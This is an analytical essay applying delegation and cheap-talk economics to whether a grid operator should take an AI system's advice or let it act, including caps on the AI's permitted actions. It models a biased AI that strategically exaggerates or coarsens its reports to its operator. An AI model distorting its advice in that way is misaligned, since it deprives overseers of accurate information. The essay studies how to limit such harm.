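# Irreversible and catastrophic losses in the choice between AI advice and AI autonomy

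## Advice, delegation and the assumption of quadratic loss

People who know less than an AI system can use its knowledge by taking its advice and making the decision themselves, or by handing it the decision. Economists have studied the same choice since the 1970s, between managers and workers or investors and financial advisers. Their best-known result favours handing over the decision when the better-informed party has only slightly different aims. That result depends on how one measures the loss from a mistake. Most of the models use quadratic loss, which is the square of the mistake, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad, and equal mistakes in either direction are equally bad. This is a poor description of some decisions that people might give to AI systems, where a mistake could kill a great many people or do damage that nobody can repair. It is not obvious whether losses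 of that kind justify leaving the decision to a human when the AI knows far more.

Suppose a power line has failed and the lines around it are carrying too much current. Somebody has to cut power to part of the region quickly or the failure will spread. An AI system that reads every sensor on the network can work out how much demand to disconnect, but the human operator can't do so in time. The operator is the principal, the person whose interests the decision should serve. The AI is the agent, the better-informed party. Under advice, the AI reports its information and the operator decides how much to cut. Under delegation, she lets the AI decide and throw the switches itself. The AI's bias is the difference between the cut it would choose and the cut she would choose with the same information. Perhaps its developers trained it to treat a spreading blackout as worse than she does, so it would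 always choose a slightly larger cut.

Advice and delegation lead to different outcomes when the operator can adjust the amount the AI recommends. If the only options were "shut down" and "don't", and she always followed the recommendation, the outcomes would be the same.

### The standard model

Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, call the usual set-up the "workhorse model" of the field. The state of the world, x, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. On the grid, x is the share of the section's demand that needs to be disconnected. Only the AI sees x. Someone then chooses an action a, the share to disconnect. The operator's loss is (a − x)², so her ideal action is x. The AI's loss is (a − x − b)², so its ideal action is x + b, where b is the bias. Both sides know b. If b is 0.1, the AI always prefers to cut ten percentage points more than the operator would.

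When the AI advises, it can send any message without penalty, and the operator can't verify what it says. Economists call this cheap talk. The operator also can't commit in advance to a response, so once she has heard the message, she does whatever looks best to her.

Ottaviani (2000) says in *The Economics of Advice* that he assumes quadratic loss and a uniform state because they keep the algebra manageable and give exact, comparable answers. With quadratic loss, the operator's best action is the average of the states she still thinks possible, and her expected loss is the variance that remains after she hears the message.

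### Why biased advice is coarse

Suppose the operator took exact numbers at face value. If the true state were 0.4, the AI would want a cut of 0.5, so it would report 0.5. She knows about the bias and would learn to subtract 0.1. But then the AI would do better to report 0.6, and she would have to subtract 0.2. Each correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, so there is no stable way for the AI to communicate exact numbers.

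A vaguer language can. Let the AI say only "low" or "high", and let the boundary between the two words lie at some state y. On hearing "low" the operator picks the middle of the low range, y/2. On hearing "high" she picks the middle of the high range, (y + 1)/2. For the AI to use the words honestly, it must be exactly indifferent between them when the state is y. Its preferred action there, y + 0.1, therefore has to lie halfway between her two responses:

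y + 0.1 = y/2 + 1/4, which gives y = 0.3.

The AI says "low" when the state is between 0 and 0.3, and the operator cuts 0.15. It says "high" when the state is between 0.3 and 1, and she cuts 0.65. At the boundary, the AI's preferred cut is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of hers. It therefore prefers the result of saying "low" when the state is below 0.3 and the result of saying "high" when the state is above 0.3. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

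Three words would be too many, because the same indifference condition, applied at every boundary, makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Three intervals would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, for a total of at least 1.2, but the range from 0 to 1 has a length of only 1. The intervals grow because the AI has a motive to exaggerate, so its high reports have to be vaguer to stay believable.

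Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of this kind of game, the agent reveals only which interval contains the state. A *Corrigendum* by Kono and Kandori (2021) corrects errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands. The argument doesn't require quadratic loss. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) graduate course at MIT gives a short version. For any two actions that the agent can bring about by its choice of words, there is a state in which the agent is indifferent between them. In that state, both the agent's ideal action and the principal's ideal action lie between the two. Those ideals are at least the bias apart, so the two actions must be too. Only a limited number of actions that far apart fit into a limited range, which limits the number of useful messages.

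There is always an equilibrium in which the operator ignores everything the AI reports, so the AI has no reason to report anything useful. Economists usually set this equilibrium aside when a more informative one exists, because with quadratic loss both parties expect to do better with more information. The comparison below likewise assumes that the operator and the AI play a more informative equilibrium when one exists.

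### Advice against delegation

Suppose the AI's bias is 0.1. If the operator has no information, she cuts one half, and her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or 0.0833. With advice, she learns only whether the state is in the lower interval, of length 0.3, or the upper one, of length 0.7. An interval of length L leaves a variance of L²/12, and the state falls in it with probability L, so her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.0308. More than nine tenths of that loss comes from the upper interval. With delegation, the AI always cuts 0.1 too much, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

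Delegation wins by a factor of three. It also has the better worst case: a mistake under advice can be as large as 0.35, while a mistake under delegation is never anything but 0.1. (The model lets the AI choose an action above 1, which no grid allows. Stopping it at 1 would lower the delegation loss slightly, to 0.0093.)

In general the loss under delegation is b², and the loss under the best advice is

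1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

where N is the number of messages, the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Messages N | Loss under advice | Loss under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

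When the bias b is small, the loss under advice is about b/3, while the loss under delegation is proportional to b². Halving the bias therefore roughly halves the loss under advice but cuts the loss under delegation to a quarter. This is why the case for delegation in these models is so strong when the agent is nearly aligned.

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the AI can't tell the operator anything she would believe. But she still does better to let it decide than to decide in ignorance, as long as the bias b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.289, where b² reaches 1/12. Above that, she should ignore the AI and cut one half. Ottaviani points out that informative advice doesn't beat delegation at any bias in this model.

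0.289 is also the standard deviation of the state, which measures how much the operator doesn't know. This is the intuition behind a more general result in Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), that a principal does better to delegate than to listen so long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. If the operator already knew from her instruments that the right cut lay between 0.45 and 0.55, a bias of 0.1 would be far too large to accept, and she should cut one half without involving the AI. Dessein's result covers other loss functions and distributions, but the losses must still be symmetric. The 2000 working paper version notes that the benefit of delegation also varies with the principal's risk aversion, and the published paper adds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off.

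In this model, the advantage of delegation depends on the operator committing not to revise the AI's choice. Under advice, she always does what seems best to her given what she has heard, so the AI holds information back. Under delegation, she accepts an action that she would want to change if she could see the state. If she could still revise the AI's choice, she would subtract 0.1 from it, the AI would adjust its choices in advance, and the game would become the same as advice.

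Better communication is a poor substitute for delegation. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) asked how much the principal could gain from several rounds of talk, or from a neutral mediator who garbles the messages in a helpful way. They proved that her loss can't fall below b(1 − b)/3 as long as she makes the final decision. At a bias of b = 0.1, this minimum is 0.03, compared with a loss of 0.0308 from a single message.

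Delegation still beats any informative advice when the AI is sometimes wrong, because the same errors also affect its advice. In Ottaviani's model, the agent sees the true state with probability t and otherwise receives pure noise, without knowing which it got. The expected loss under delegation is then (1 − t²)/12 + b². If the AI is right four times in five and has a bias of 0.1, the operator's expected loss is 0.04, of which 0.03 comes from error.

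The standard model uses one number to describe everything the operator doesn't know, and some of its results change in richer settings. Aybas and Callander (2023), in *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study problems where much is unknown about each of many possible actions. They find an equilibrium in which advice leads to exactly the action the adviser would have chosen with full authority, so the operator keeps the decision but still gets the AI's preferred action. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, similarly find that a principal with the formal right to decide, but little information, will rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposals for fear of picking something worse. A human who signs off on an AI's recommendations may be in that position, in which case the choice between advice and delegation matters less than it seems to.

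People also communicate more honestly than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory game in which a worker, but not a manager, saw which of four situations they were in. Their interests matched in three of the situations and clashed in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted mainly when they clashed, so their messages carried more information than most of the equilibrium predictions allowed. Managers often kept the decision and relied on these messages. The experiment doesn't refute Dessein, because both players were human and their interests clashed only in some situations, whereas the standard model assumes a constant bias. But it suggests that 0.0308 may overstate the loss from relying on advice in practice.

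### What quadratic loss leaves out

Work on AI also uses quadratic loss. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which models people deciding whether to delegate to generative AI, treats the loss from the system's bias as the average of the squared bias. That may be good enough for everyday tasks, but it hides several things in the case of the grid.

Quadratic loss ignores the direction of a mistake. Cutting electricity use by ten points too much leaves some homes without power unnecessarily, but cutting it by ten points too little may black out the whole region. A loss is asymmetric when mistakes in one direction are worse than equal mistakes in the other, so it matters a good deal which way the AI tends to err.

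Another is extreme losses. In the example above, no loss exceeds 0.1225, the square of 0.35, because both the state and the operator's responses stay between 0 and 1. Real losses can go far beyond their ordinary range. A loss is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average, or even to make the average infinite. The average is infinite if, for example, the chance of exceeding a given size only halves each time the size doubles. A catastrophic loss is a single loss so large that no plausible run of good decisions elsewhere would make up for it. Whether a loss is catastrophic depends on the size of that one outcome, not on how the probabilities fall off as outcomes get worse.

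The standard model also leaves out what happens after somebody acts. In a control room, an operator who has disconnected too many people can reconnect them ten minutes later, so the harm from her mistake depends on how soon she notices it and whether she can correct it. An action is irreversible if nobody can later undo its effects without unacceptable expense or harm.

Each of these properties can occur without the others, though people often confuse them and big disasters tend to combine them. An electricity company that buys too little power for tomorrow pays more for the shortfall than it would have wasted on an equal surplus. That loss is asymmetric, but it is modest, and the company can try again the next day. A small firm that trades power may find that a few price spikes account for most of its losses over ten years, whether it had bet on rising or falling prices. Its losses are heavy-tailed,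 but it can still pay them and carry on. Felling a three-hundred-year-old oak to clear a power line is irreversible but not catastrophic.

Catastrophic losses that are neither irreversible nor heavy-tailed are harder to find, because very large harms usually include deaths, which are irreversible. The nearest case is perhaps a switching error with a known one-in-a-thousand chance of blacking out a whole country for a day. If nobody dies, power returns and the economy recovers, the loss may be enormous but not permanent. It also has no heavy tail, since there are only two possible outcomes and the operator knows the odds of both.

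The last gap concerns b, the bias, which the model treats as a fixed number that both sides know. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call that assumption unrealistic for AI systems. This seems right, because an operator might have good evidence about how an AI behaves on ordinary days and very little about what it would do in an emergency it had never met. The ranking of advice and delegation can flip once the bias is uncertain. In a variant that Ottaviani works out, the AI is equally likely to lean up or down by 0.1, and the operator doesn't know which. Her loss from delegation is still 0.01. But advice now carries much more information, since on average she has no reason to discount it, and her expected loss from advice is only about 0.0087 in the equilibrium he describes.

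Keeping the decision with the operator does not by itself avoid irreversible harm. Waiting for a human to review the situation sometimes keeps every option open, but not on an overloaded grid, where transformers overheat and no later decision can restore one that has burned out. If the operator needs four minutes to check the AI's recommendation and the transformer fails in three, it is lost because she took the time to check.

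## How the shape of the loss changes the choice when the AI's bias is known

In the standard model, suppose the operator knows the AI's bias and mistakes of equal size do equal harm in either direction. Then the worse large mistakes are, the stronger the case for letting the AI decide instead of a human. If mistakes in one direction are more dangerous, the direction of the AI's bias also matters.

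### When large mistakes cost more

This example keeps the power grid and the bias of 0.1, but the loss is now the size of the mistake raised to a power k. Doubling the mistake doubles the loss when k is 1, quadruples it when k is 2 (quadratic loss), and multiplies it by sixteen when k is 4. The operator's expected losses are as follows.

| Power k | Deciding with no information | Advice | Delegation | Advice loss divided by delegation loss |
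|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.1 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.01 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.00213 | 0.0001 | 21 |

The units change from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

The AI's messages are the same in every row. The boundary between "low" and "high" stays at 0.3 because the operator's two responses are equally far from the AI's preferred cut at that point, which makes them equally bad under any symmetric loss, however steeply it rises.

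Her responses don't change either. When she hears "high", she knows only that the state is between 0.3 and 1, with every value equally likely. Her best choice is the midpoint of that range under any symmetric and convex loss, where convex means that each further step away from the ideal adds at least as much loss as the one before. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal limited authority for principal*, use this fact to show that under every such loss the distance between one response and the next grows by 4b, as it does with quadratic loss.

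A steeper loss therefore changes only how much is lost from each mistake. Under advice, mistakes exceed 0.1 in 60% of cases and 0.2 in 30%, and the largest is 0.35. Under delegation, the AI's small, known bias makes every mistake 0.1, and the large mistakes all come from the operator's ignorance. When k is 1, the loss from a mistake of 0.35 is 3.5 times the loss from a mistake of 0.1, but when k is 4 it is 150 times as large.

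This argument works for every symmetric convex loss. With two messages, the average size of the operator's mistake under advice is 1/8 + 2b². That exceeds b, the mistake under delegation, by 2(b − 1/4)², which is never negative. The difference is also positive with three or more messages. So delegation has the smaller average mistake whenever the bias is low enough for the AI to communicate anything useful. Under a convex loss, mistakes of varying size give an expected loss at least as large as a constant mistake equal to their average, so the variation under advice can only increase its expected loss.

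The gap becomes enormous when the bias is small. Kolotilin and colleagues calculate that the loss is then about b to the power k under delegation, and about

2(2b)^(k/2) / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

under advice. When k is 4, halving the bias cuts the loss under advice to a quarter, but it cuts the loss under delegation to a sixteenth. With a bias of 0.01, advice costs about 33 times as much as delegation under quadratic loss and about 2,600 times as much when k is 4.

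A steeper loss also raises the bias that the operator should tolerate when she would believe nothing the AI could tell her. Her choice is then between delegating and cutting one half without the AI's information. Delegation is better for any bias up to 0.25 when k is 1, 0.289 when k is 2 and 0.334 when k is 4. As k grows, this threshold approaches 0.5, the largest mistake she could make by cutting one half. An operator who cared only about the worst case would therefore delegate to any AI with a known bias below 0.5.

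Economists would call an operator with a higher k more risk-averse, because she minds an uncertain mistake more than a certain one of the same average size. In the uniform model, the risk aversion that Dessein mentions makes delegation more valuable. Kolotilin and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call limited authority, in which the principal rules out some actions in advance but makes the final choice among the rest.

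The grid operator might configure her switches so that she can cut only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of demand. The AI recommends one of the five, and she has no reason to overrule it, because the neighbouring options look no better to her. When k is 1, her expected loss is 0.09, slightly better than delegation's 0.1. When k is 2, it is 0.0113, slightly worse than delegation's 0.01, and when k is 4, it is 0.00026, more than twice the loss from delegation. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that for any bias below 0.5 there is a cutoff for k, with limited authority better below it and delegation better above it. They attribute this to the loss from delegation being certain, while the loss from keeping the final choice is random. The theorem doesn't cover plain advice, but the same mechanism produces the numbers in the table.

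### Exceptions

The argument fails if the loss isn't convex. Suppose the grid survives whenever the cut is within some tolerance of the right amount and collapses otherwise, and that all collapses are equally bad. If the tolerance is 0.12, an AI with a bias of 0.1 never causes a collapse, whereas an operator relying on its advice causes one in 52% of cases. If the tolerance is 0.08, the AI causes a collapse every time, and the operator in 68% of cases. The operator's percentages are higher than any real grid's failure rate because the operator starts out knowing almost nothing. An operator who wants to delegate therefore needs to know the grid's tolerance as well as the AI's bias.

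A steeper loss also makes no difference to some yes-or-no decisions. *Accept or Reject* analyses a principal with no information who must approve or refuse a project. In her case, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation, and a larger bias makes her more likely to approve a bad project. Many of the gravest decisions, such as whether to launch a missile, are yes-or-no, and the calculations about how much demand to disconnect are a poor guide to them.

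Choosing what the AI can see may also make its advice honest. In *Information and Communication in Organizations*, Deimen and Szalay study an adviser and a decision-maker who want different but related things, with losses at least as steep as quadratic. A third party, such as a company's headquarters, controls how accurately the adviser can observe its own ideal action. With the right amount of noise, the action that looks best to the adviser is also the best one for the decision-maker, given what the adviser recommends. The adviser then reports honestly, the decision-maker follows the advice, and everyone does exactly as well as under delegation.

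An organisation that controls an AI's inputs might try something similar. But Deimen and Szalay assume that the two parties' disagreements are random and average out to zero. Their result gives no reason to think that adding noise to an AI's sensors would remove a systematic bias, such as one towards always cutting ten points too much.

### When extreme situations are more common

Large mistakes can also matter more because extreme situations are more frequent. *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2024) keeps quadratic loss and changes the probabilities. In its model, an expert advises a decision-maker who suffers a loss when she departs from her plan, and the expert doesn't share that loss. If the situation calls for a departure of size θ, the expert wants exactly θ, but the decision-maker wants only θ/(1 + γ), where γ measures how large her loss from departing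 is. They agree when no departure is needed, and their disagreement grows without limit as the situation becomes more extreme.

Deimen and Szalay compare two ways of making this world riskier. If every surprise doubles in size, the losses under advice and delegation both quadruple, so the better arrangement stays the same. The ranking can change if very small and very large surprises become more common and medium-sized ones less common, with the overall variance unchanged. Advice then gets worse relative to delegation, at least when the decision-maker loses enough by departing from her plan, because her reluctance to depart makes her respond too little to the largest surprises. This happens, for example, when a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, replaces the normal distribution.

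Deimen and Szalay illustrate this with the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where a blowout in 2010 caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP owned the drilling rights and had budgeted time and money for the well, so any change of procedure was costly to it. Experts had advised changes to its procedures, and it went ahead with 6 centralizers, devices that keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole, instead of 16. The case shows how a decision-maker can hear a warning and respond too weakly because she pays for the response. Deimen and Szalay don't claim that their model adequately describes the accident, and one case can't show that giving contractors the decision would have been safer in general.

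A grid operator could be in a similar position if angry customers blame her for each neighbourhood she disconnects. She would then tend to cut less power than the AI recommends, and the gap would be widest in the worst emergencies. Whether the AI is biased or the operator is too timid depends on whose losses should count.

### Evidence from companies

If the theory is right, one might expect companies in riskier businesses to delegate more. Roider (2009), in *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope*, reviews evidence that they do. A study of retail banking found that volatile, innovative and fast-growing banks gave their branch managers more authority. Franchisees have much more freedom than managers of shops that a chain runs itself, and chains were also more likely to franchise in sectors where more outlets closed. French and British manufacturers were more often decentralised if they were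 young, near the technological frontier or in more varied surroundings.

These studies only weakly support the argument about steep losses. They measure how uncertain a business is, not how quickly its losses grow with the size of a mistake. A shop's closure is also an ordinary commercial loss, and nobody chose these firms to study catastrophes.

Roider gives two rival explanations. In the first, due to Prendergast, a boss who can't tell which task is right lets the worker choose and pays for results. In the second, Roider's own model, the principal doesn't mind risk but the agent does. A principal who keeps control will always pick the most profitable course, which is also the riskiest, and an agent who foresees this puts in less effort. When the risk is high enough, the principal does better to let the agent play safe, because the agent then works harder.

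Roider's historical example is the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded fur from a few forts on the shore of Hudson Bay and received orders from London by ship once a year. The rival North West Company sent its traders far inland and let them decide for themselves. By 1809 it had 80% of the market, even though its costs were twice as high. The example may be good evidence about the effects of motivation and slow communication, but neither is an obvious reason to let an AI system make decisions. An AI doesn't need the promise of an easier life to work hard, although it may well have the advantage of being on the spot.

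### When one direction is more dangerous

Every loss so far has been symmetric, but on a real grid, cutting too little demand is worse than cutting too much. This is easier to model if the action is the amount of demand left connected, in gigawatts. The mistake e is the amount left connected minus the ideal amount, so a positive e is dangerous and a negative e is overcautious.

Statisticians often describe such cases with LINEX loss, short for "linear-exponential":

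exp(a·e) − a·e − 1.

The number a sets how lopsided the loss is. As mistakes get larger, the exponential term soon dominates for dangerous ones and the loss grows roughly exponentially, while for cautious ones that term shrinks towards zero and the loss grows roughly in a straight line. When a is 4, leaving 0.3 gigawatts too much connected gives a loss of 1.12, and leaving 0.3 gigawatts too little connected gives a loss of 0.50. When a is 8, these losses rise to 7.62 and 1.49.

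Suppose the operator has to decide alone. She has an unbiased estimate of the right amount, and her error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It would be foolish to aim for her estimate, because the errors on the dangerous side cost more. If she aims m gigawatts below it, her expected loss is

exp(a²σ²/2 − a·m) + a·m − 1.

Her best margin is m = aσ²/2, which makes the exponential term equal to 1 and leaves her an expected loss of a²σ²/2. A fully informed AI with a bias of b, measured in the dangerous direction, always errs by b, so its loss is exp(ab) − ab − 1. Delegation is better whenever the AI's loss is smaller than hers.

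The table below gives the limits on the AI's bias when σ = 0.3. The second column compares the loss from leaving 0.3 gigawatts too much connected with the loss from leaving 0.3 gigawatts too little connected.

| a | Cost ratio, dangerous to cautious | Operator's margin | Operator's loss | Largest tolerable bias towards danger | Largest tolerable bias towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
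| 4 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 79 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

When a is close to 0, the loss is almost quadratic, and the operator should accept any bias smaller than her own standard deviation. As the loss becomes more lopsided, she should accept less bias towards danger and much more towards caution. She should accept more caution from the AI because she is uninformed and has to be very cautious herself. When a is 8, she leaves on average 0.36 gigawatts less connected than the ideal amount. An AI that always leaves 0.36 gigawatts too little connected is no more cautious than she is, and it avoids her random errors.

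I find the column for danger more surprising.

When a is 20, a dangerous mistake of 0.3 gigawatts causes 79 times the loss of a cautious one of the same size, but the operator should still delegate to an AI biased towards danger by up to 0.15 gigawatts. When a is 50, the ratio exceeds 200,000 and the limit is about 0.095 gigawatts. The limit falls slowly because the operator's own loss also rises with a, and she can reduce that loss only by adding an ever larger margin. The limit eventually reaches zero because the AI's loss grows exponentially with a, while hers grows with the square of a.

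The rows with high values of a are less reliable. When a is 20, the operator's best margin depends largely on surprises of around 1.8 gigawatts. These are six standard deviations from her estimate, and she has probably never seen one. If the normal distribution understates how often they happen, her margin is too small and her real loss is higher than 18.

These figures overstate the case for delegation because they compare it with a human who gets no advice. Suppose the AI's advice, or better instruments of her own, halved the operator's standard deviation to 0.15 and left her errors normally distributed. When a is 4, her loss would fall from 0.72 to 0.18. She should then delegate only if the AI's bias is below about 0.14 towards danger or 0.17 towards caution. Cheap talk wouldn't leave her errors normally distributed. The message boundaries would also move, because under an asymmetric loss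 her best response to a message is no longer the middle of the interval. Still, any useful advice narrows the range of biases she should accept.

The assumption that the AI is fully informed matters even more. Suppose the AI has a standard deviation of 0.2, against the operator's 0.3, and its developers trained it to minimise squared error. It has no bias in the ordinary sense, but it aims at its best estimate with no safety margin. When a is 8, its expected loss is exp(1.28) − 1, or 2.60, only slightly better than the operator's 2.88. If its standard deviation were 0.21, its loss would be 3.10, and the operator would do better alone, despite knowing much less. With a margin of 0.16 gigawatts, the AI with a standard deviation of 0.2 would lose only 1.28. A better-informed AI can therefore make worse decisions than the operator if it treats errors in both directions alike when the operator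 loses more from errors in one direction.

### How much the operator has to know about the bias

All of these comparisons assume that the operator reliably knows the AI's bias, but she doesn't need to know it exactly. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who has no probabilities for the state and judges an arrangement by its worst-case regret, the furthest her result could fall short of a benchmark. When the bias could be anything from 0 to b, her lowest achievable worst-case regret is the same as if the bias were b for certain, because under any fixed set of permitted actions a smaller bias never leaves her worse off.

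That proof uses quadratic loss and a bias whose direction the principal knows. Under LINEX loss, a similar result holds for a fully informed AI with complete freedom to choose, because the loss from delegating to it keeps rising as its bias moves away from zero in either direction. If the operator is sure the bias is at most 0.1 gigawatts either way, and a is 4, the most she can lose by delegating is 0.092, far less than the 0.72 she would lose by deciding alone.

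But she has to be sure of the limit. Suppose a is 8 and there is one chance in a thousand that the AI is biased one gigawatt towards danger. That possibility alone adds 2.97 to her expected loss from delegation, which is more than the 2.88 she would lose by deciding alone. Under quadratic loss it would add 0.001, about 1% of what she would lose by deciding alone.

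## Limits on the range of actions the AI may take

The operator can also decide in advance which actions to permit and let the AI choose among them. She might wire the switches so that the AI can disconnect at most 90% of demand. Economists have studied such rules since the late 1970s, when Holmström began the work he published as *On the Theory of Delegation* in 1984. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) lists applications to tariffs, price regulation and government budgets. The principal in these models can't pay the agent for choosing well, so she can influence it only through the set of permitted actions.

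### The best cap in the uniform model

In the standard model with a cap at c, the AI cuts x + b whenever that is below c, and otherwise it cuts c. The operator's expected quadratic loss is

b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term comes from the states where the AI chooses freely and cuts b too much. The second comes from states where the cap binds but the AI still cuts too much, and the third from the highest states, where the cap makes it cut too little. Raising the cap slightly adds to the loss at a rate of b² and reduces it at a rate of (1 − c)². These rates are equal when c = 1 − b, so that is the best cap, and the expected loss becomes

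b² − (4/3)b³.

At a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.01 under unlimited delegation and 0.0308 under advice. Melumad and Shibano proved in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991) that no other fixed set of permitted actions gives a lower loss in this model.

The cap removes 13% of the loss from delegation when the bias is 0.1 and 40% when it is 0.3. At a bias of 0.3, the operator would rather decide with no information than give the AI complete freedom, but a cap of 0.7 reduces the loss from delegation to 0.054. Delegation with the right cap is better than deciding with no information at any bias below 0.5.

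A steeper loss function doesn't call for a tighter cap if the operator knows the AI's bias, b. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, proves that the best cap stays at 1 − b under any symmetric, strictly convex loss function. With that cap, the largest shortfall is b, the same size as the AI's ordinary mistake, so the two cause equal losses however steep the function is.

### When a cap is the best limit

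Sometimes the operator can do better than a cap by permitting an unusual set of actions. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the AI has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants to cut 0.1 more than it should. Suppose the right cut is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If the operator permits only those two cuts, the AI picks 0.4 when it wants 0.5 and 0.9 when it wants 1, so it always makes the right cut. The best cap is 0.9, which lets the AI cut 0.5 when the right cut is 0.4 and gives an expected loss of 0.005.

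Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that allowing every action between two limits is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, found conditions that also cover other loss functions. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, reached the same conditions from weaker technical assumptions, for a class of preferences that includes quadratic loss.

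The conditions for a cap are roughly that high states don't become rare too quickly and that the operator doesn't gain by permitting anything above the cap. The first condition matters because, when the operator forbids a band of middle actions, the AI rounds its preferred cut down in the lower half of the band and up in the upper half. If the lower states are much more common, the AI mostly rounds down, which offsets its bias and makes forbidding the band worthwhile.

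To state this exactly, let F(x) be the probability that the state is at most x, and f(x) its density. Let m(x) be the rate at which the operator's loss rises if the action goes slightly above the one the AI prefers in state x. Let κ be the smallest ratio, over all states and actions, between the curvature of the operator's loss and the curvature of the AI's. If one scales the state so that each unit adds one to the AI's marginal gain from a higher action, then

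κF(x) + m(x)f(x)

must never fall as x rises through the states where the AI chooses freely. With quadratic loss and a constant bias, this reduces to F(x) + b·f(x). The density can then fall by at most a factor of about 2.7 each time the state rises by b. A uniform density doesn't fall at all, so it passes easily.

In the quadratic case, the other condition requires the cap to equal the average of the states in which it binds. It also requires that, for any higher threshold t, the average of the states above t be no more than t + b, the action the AI would choose at t.

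A cap can be the wrong tool for an AI that reacts too weakly. Melumad and Shibano studied a principal who wants the action to respond to the state more than twice as strongly as the agent wants it to. When the agent's preferred action is too high in the mildest states and too low in the most extreme ones, the principal does best by permitting only two actions, one below and one above anything the agent would choose freely.

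Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's main example is the regulation of a monopolist that knows its own costs. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should set a price cap. The cap should be higher if the firm can shut down, because a shutdown destroys all the benefit of trade.

### Losses that are severe on one side

Caps are most useful when the dangerous mistakes all lie in one direction. Suppose customers want two gigawatts, but after a failure the lines can safely carry only between zero and one gigawatt, with every value equally likely. The action is again the amount left connected, and the loss is LINEX with a = 8. The AI is biased by 0.1 gigawatts towards leaving too much connected.

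The best cap makes the loss from the largest cautious mistake it causes equal to the loss from the AI's ordinary dangerous mistake. Leaving 0.1 gigawatts too much connected gives a loss of 0.43, and leaving too little connected gives the same loss when the shortfall is 0.136 gigawatts. The best cap is therefore 0.864 gigawatts, compared with 0.9 under a symmetric loss. When a is 20, the best cap is 0.73 gigawatts.

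If the operator is certain of the bias, the cap only lowers her expected loss from 0.43 to 0.36. A cap makes far more difference if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI is biased towards danger by a whole gigawatt. The best cap is then 0.78 gigawatts.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Operator decides with no information | 1.92 |
| AI has complete freedom | 3.40 |
| AI has a cap of 0.78 gigawatts | 0.44 |

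Adding a cap means the operator should delegate the decision instead of keeping it, even though she trusts the AI no more than before. Without the cap, an AI that leaves a gigawatt too much connected causes a loss of 2,972. With it, the worst loss is 506, which happens only if the lines can carry nothing. The cap doesn't stop the AI from being too cautious, but disconnecting everybody when the lines could have carried a full gigawatt causes a loss of only 7.

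This assumes that the switches enforce the cap. A written instruction that the AI can ignore isn't a cap in this sense.

### One cap for an AI of unknown bias

An operator who doesn't know the AI's bias could try to learn it by offering the AI a choice between two sets of permitted actions before it sees the state. But an AI with a larger bias would prefer the set with the higher cap, which is the one she would least like it to have. She can discourage that choice by forbidding some middle actions in the set. An AI with a small bias might still choose this set despite the gap, to keep the lowest actions, which matter little to the more biased AI.

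Tanner shows how such a gap affects the operator. Suppose the AI's bias is 0.1 and she forbids cuts between 0.4 and 0.6. Where the AI would have chosen a cut in that range, its mistakes now vary evenly from 0 to 0.2 instead of always being 0.1. The average mistake is the same, so if her loss is proportional to the mistake, her average loss doesn't change. If her loss is the square of the mistake, her average loss in those states rises from 0.01 to 0.0133. The spread would hurt her more if her loss grew more steeply with the mistake.

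Risk aversion therefore favours a simple rule. When the loss is the mistake raised to a power k of 2 or more, Tanner proves that the operator should offer every type of AI the same cap, whatever probabilities she gives to the different biases. When k is below 2 and all the possible biases are below 0.5, she does better by offering a choice of sets of permitted actions, some with gaps. The proof assumes a uniform state, a bias that doesn't depend on the state, and a known direction of bias.

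The steepness of the loss does affect the cap here. Suppose there are nine chances in ten that the bias is 0.1 and one in ten that it is 0.4. Balancing the gains and losses from a slightly higher cap, as before, gives

(1 − c)^k = 0.9 × 0.1^k + 0.1 × 0.4^k.

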